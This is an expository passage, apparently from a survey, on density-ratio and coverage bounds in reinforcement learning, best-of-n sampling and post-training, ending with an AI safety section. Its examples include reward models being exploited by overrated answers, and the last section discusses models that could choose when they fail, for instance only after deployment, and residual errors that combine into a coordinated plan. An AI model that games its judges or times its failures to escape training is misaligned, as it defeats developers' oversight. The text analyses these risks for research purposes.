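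In offline reinforcement learning, the data are a fixed log of past steps, and P is the distribution of pairs in the log. The learned policy falls short of the best possible reward by at most 1/(1 − γ) times the sum of two averages of the gap between f and its backup. One average is over the pairs the best policy visits, and the other over the pairs the learned policy visits. The learned policy depends on f, so the guarantee has to cover a Q that is settled only after training.

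### Concentrability and coverability

The concentrability coefficient C_conc is the smallest number such that no policy in the class visits any set of pairs more than C_conc times as often as the log contains them. This cap on the density ratio holds for all the policies at once, and it can be enormous. If 20 left-or-right choices lead to about a million different endpoints, a log of random choices reaches each endpoint about one time in a million, while some policy reaches it every time, so C_conc is about a million.

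An online learner collects its own data, so there is no fixed log to compare with. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*, therefore define coverability, C_cov, as the lowest concentrability that any data distribution could achieve, even one designed by somebody who knows the environment. For a single step, it has a simple formula:

C_cov = sum over all pairs of the highest probability with which any policy reaches that pair.

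A data distribution with cap C must give each pair at least 1/C times that pair's highest probability. Since the data probabilities add up to 1, C must be at least the sum of these highest probabilities. A data distribution proportional to them has a cap equal to that sum.

For the 20 choices, the sum is about a million, so no log would help much. But coverability can be small even when there are a huge number of states. Suppose a video game has ten underlying situations and two actions, and each screen image reveals which situation the player is in. Then C_cov is at most 20, however many images there are.

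Xie and colleagues prove that low coverability is enough for an online learner to do well, even if it doesn't know which data distribution would be best. They analyse an existing algorithm, GOLF, which keeps every value function that is consistent with its own backup on the data so far. It then follows the one that predicts the most reward. Either the policy collects about as much reward as predicted, or the new data count against that function. Over T episodes of H steps each, with a total reward of at most 1 per episode, the regret is of order H·√(C_cov·T), ignoring logarithmic factors and the size of the function class. As in the previous section's game with an unknown P, the bound grows with the square root of the coverage constant, not with its logarithm.

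Some offline methods need the log to cover only the best policy. The existence of such a log can't be enough for online learning, because every environment has one, namely the data the best policy would generate. Even the environment with a million endpoints has one, and finding the best endpoint there may take about a million attempts.

### Misspecification in reinforcement learning

Amortila and colleagues apply disagreement-based regression to both settings. They assume that some function in the class is within ε∞ of its own backup everywhere, and that every function's backup is within ε∞ of some member of the class. Their offline method starts from an existing minimax algorithm, which scores each candidate by how much better another function in the class fits the candidate's backup. They add only the filter from disagreement-based regression, which ignores pairs where the two functions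 nearly agree.

With the filter, the policy's shortfall is at most of order

ε∞/(1 − γ) + √(C_conc·log(|F|/δ)/n)/(1 − γ).

Without it, the first term is ε∞·√C_conc/(1 − γ). The factor √C_conc is a square root because the shortfall depends on the size of the errors, not their squares. For ε∞ = 0.01, C_conc = 100 and γ = 0.9, the part of the shortfall that more data can't remove falls from about 1 to about 0.1, ignoring constants, when the highest possible reward is 10.

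Using the same filter in GOLF gives regret of order ε∞·H·T plus the term that Xie and colleagues obtained. Misspecification can still add up to about ε∞·H of regret per episode, but without a factor of C_cov. Both methods are as computationally hard as disagreement-based regression.

Earlier lower bounds showed that amplification is unavoidable, but they assume less about the data. They use the Bellman transfer coefficient, which limits only how much the average squared gap between a function and its approximate backup can grow from the log to a policy's own distribution. This coefficient is never larger than C_conc and can be much smaller. In the earlier straight-line example with a density ratio of 1,000, the average squared gap between two lines can grow only about fourfold.

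The coefficient can also be finite when C_conc is infinite, in which case the learner has to extrapolate to pairs it has never seen. Suppose each action has d features. A linear function can be large at one action and within ε∞ of zero at exponentially many others (in d). The true values could then be exactly zero everywhere except at that one action, where the value is almost ε∞·√d. The learner sees only zeros until it happens to try that action. Under concentrability, the log must include any action that some policy takes regularly.

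Amortila and colleagues find the same separation between coverability and conditions based on Bellman errors in the online setting. It applies only to learners whose data requirements don't grow with the number of states, because other learners could avoid misspecification by estimating every value separately.

### Choosing the best of n answers

A simple way to improve a language model's answers is best-of-n sampling, in which the model samples n answers to the same prompt and the system returns the one that a reward model scores highest. The system can return an answer from a set A only if at least one of the n samples is in A, which has probability at most n·P(A). Selection is therefore a shift with C = n, however bad the reward model is.

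*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that best-of-n never returns an answer that the original model couldn't produce, and that the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n. For n = 1,000 this bound is only 5.9, although some answers can become almost 1,000 times as likely. The divergence is an average, so it can be moderate even when rare answers become common.

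Suppose 10% of a model's answers are correct and score 0.5, and most wrong answers score 0. The reward model wrongly gives the top score of 1 to another 0.1% of answers, which are also wrong. The result depends on n as follows:

| n | Chance of returning a correct answer | Chance of returning an overrated answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 65% | 1% |
| 45 | 95% | 4% |
| 100 | 90% | 10% |
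| 1,000 | 37% | 63% |
| 10,000 | under 0.01% | over 99.99% |

More samples help at first because they make it likely that at least one answer is correct. After that, they mostly make the system more likely to choose an answer that the reward model overrates. An adversary with C = 1,000 could do slightly more damage by returning an overrated answer every time.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a general version. Let ε² be the reward model's mean squared error on the original model's answers, and compare best-of-n with some better policy. The coverage coefficient K is the average, over the better policy's answers, of how many times as likely that policy makes them as the original model does. With rewards between 0 and 1, best-of-n falls short of the better policy by at most about

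K·ln(1/ε)/n + √(n·ε²).

The first term shrinks as the samples become more likely to include a good answer. The second term is the standard density ratio bound with C = n, under a square root because ε² is a squared error. For ε² = 0.001, the second term rises from 0.1 at n = 10 to 1 at n = 1,000, where the bound is vacuous.

With the best choice of n, the shortfall is about (K·ε²)^(1/3), while no method can guarantee less than about √(K·ε²). For K = 20 and ε = 0.001, these are 0.027 and 0.0045, ignoring constants and logarithms. Best-of-n can match the lower bound's dependence on ε if, for every answer, the ratio of its probability under the better policy to its probability under the original model stays within a fixed limit.

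Increasing n widens the search for good answers but also allows a larger shift. Huang and colleagues separate the two with their InferenceTimePessimism algorithm. It aims to return each answer with its original probability multiplied by (score − λ)/β, or by zero if the score is below λ. The designer chooses β, and the algorithm estimates the λ that makes the probabilities add up to 1. No answer then becomes more than about 1/β times as likely as it was originally, however many samples the system draws.

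In the example above, β = 0.025 gives a correct answer 97% of the time and an overrated one 3% of the time, as long as there are enough samples. β = 0.005 gives a correct answer 89% of the time, so the choice of β still matters. Huang and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. With one of the reward models they used, best-of-n's accuracy rose and then fell as n grew, while their method's didn't fall.

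Best-of-n doesn't always get worse as n grows. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) compares the highest scores of correct and incorrect answers. If scores are normally distributed, an incorrect answer can score highest for large n when the incorrect answers' scores vary enough, even if correct answers score higher on average. The possible gain from a larger n is also small. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows that if answer quality is normally distributed, even a perfect judge gains at most √(2·ln n) standard deviations. Going from 100 samples to 10,000 raises this limit from 3.0 to 4.3, while C becomes 100 times as large.

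### Training on the reward

Developers also train language models directly on rewards, usually with a penalty for moving away from the original model. In the ideal case, this training multiplies each answer's probability by e^(k·reward) and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1, where k is the strength of the optimisation. The density ratio can grow exponentially with k. Suppose 0.1% of the original model's outputs are bad, but an automated judge scores them one point above the good ones. With k = 10, the trained model produces bad outputs 96% of the time.

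*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) studies how to correct the judge with a limited number of expert labels before training. The resulting loss is at most k/2 times a density ratio times the variance of the judge's remaining error on P, the distribution that supplies the labelled outputs. The ratio compares the models that training might produce with P. Here the designer can choose P, and the best choice samples each output in proportion to the highest probability that training on any plausible reward would give it. This is the same solution as for coverability.

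In their simplest model, a correction applies only to the exact output that an expert has labelled. If there are 100 equally likely bad outputs in the example above, a model trained with 49,000 labels on the original model's outputs still behaves badly at least 80% of the time, with 99% confidence. About 1,900 labels on outputs from the better distribution fix the problem. The method assumes that the judge is already fairly close to the truth, and Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge that this typically can't be verified. In their experiments on clinical notes and on sycophancy, labels from the better distribution reduced the problem, but labels on the original model's outputs did not.

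Training can also make a model less likely to produce the answers it needs to learn from. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) construct a case where the original model needs at most six attempts on average to produce a best answer. REINFORCE, the basic algorithm behind many current training methods, then makes best answers exponentially rare while the average reward keeps rising, because probability moves to answers that are good but not the best. Learning stalls for an exponentially long time, even with exact calculations and a penalty for moving away from the original model. Repeatedly resetting the penalty to measure distance from the latest model fixes this, because the penalty can then be strong at each stage without keeping the final model close to the original.

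If the original model almost never produces a correct answer, there is little to reward. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, prove for a linear model that learning from final answers alone can take a number of attempts exponential in the answer's length. Feedback after every token avoids this. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment with a similar result, in which models that initially gave the target behaviour almost no probability failed to learn it from rare rewards.

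### When a system might choose its failures

The same question matters for AI safety. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes in its research agenda that learning theory usually guarantees a success rate of 1 − ε and treats the failures as random draws from the data distribution. A sufficiently advanced model might instead control when it fails.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines how a developer might argue that an AI system doing research inside a company is safe. During training, two AI systems debate each answer in front of a judge, which is meant to keep the share of wrong outputs below ε. The developer can't tell where the remaining errors will fall, and so assumes that each has the worst possible effect and that together they may form a coordinated plan. The developer then has to show that this many errors can't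 cause an unacceptable outcome.

A density ratio bound would limit the error rate even if the system, or somebody else, influenced which cases it sees. Suppose the system fails on one case in 100,000 in training. If C = 100, it fails on at most one in 1,000 after deployment, so 10,000 decisions produce at most ten failures on average instead of 0.1. The bound doesn't limit the harm from each failure.

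Any particular C is hard to justify for a deployed system. If the system can recognise something that never occurred in training, such as a later date, it can behave well on every training case and fail only after deployment. The density ratio is then infinite. Small differences also multiply over a long task. If each of 100 steps can become 1.1 times as likely, the whole sequence can become almost 14,000 times as likely.

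Developers also can't simply measure the ratio. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) study how often a model makes an answer at least N times less likely than the data distribution does, which determines how well best-of-N can work. They point out that samples alone don't in general reveal this quantity, because the true probability of each answer in the data is unknown. Best-of-n is an exception because C = n by design, but this covers only the choice among answers to a given prompt. If some prompts also become up to 50 times as likely, the combined ratio can reach 50n.

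Buhl and colleagues rely on continued training during deployment instead of a fixed C. If a single decision can cause a loss of at most ρ and the developer retrains after every k decisions, the total loss over T decisions, relative to an aligned system, is of order ρ·k·√T, assuming a perfect training objective. This bound is useful when ρ·k is small, but not when one mistake could be disastrous, because, as UK AISI's *Learning Theory* points out, a bound on average regret still allows single errors. That page lists two open problems: how to keep the error rate at ε after deployment, and how to restrict what a system can do when it fails.
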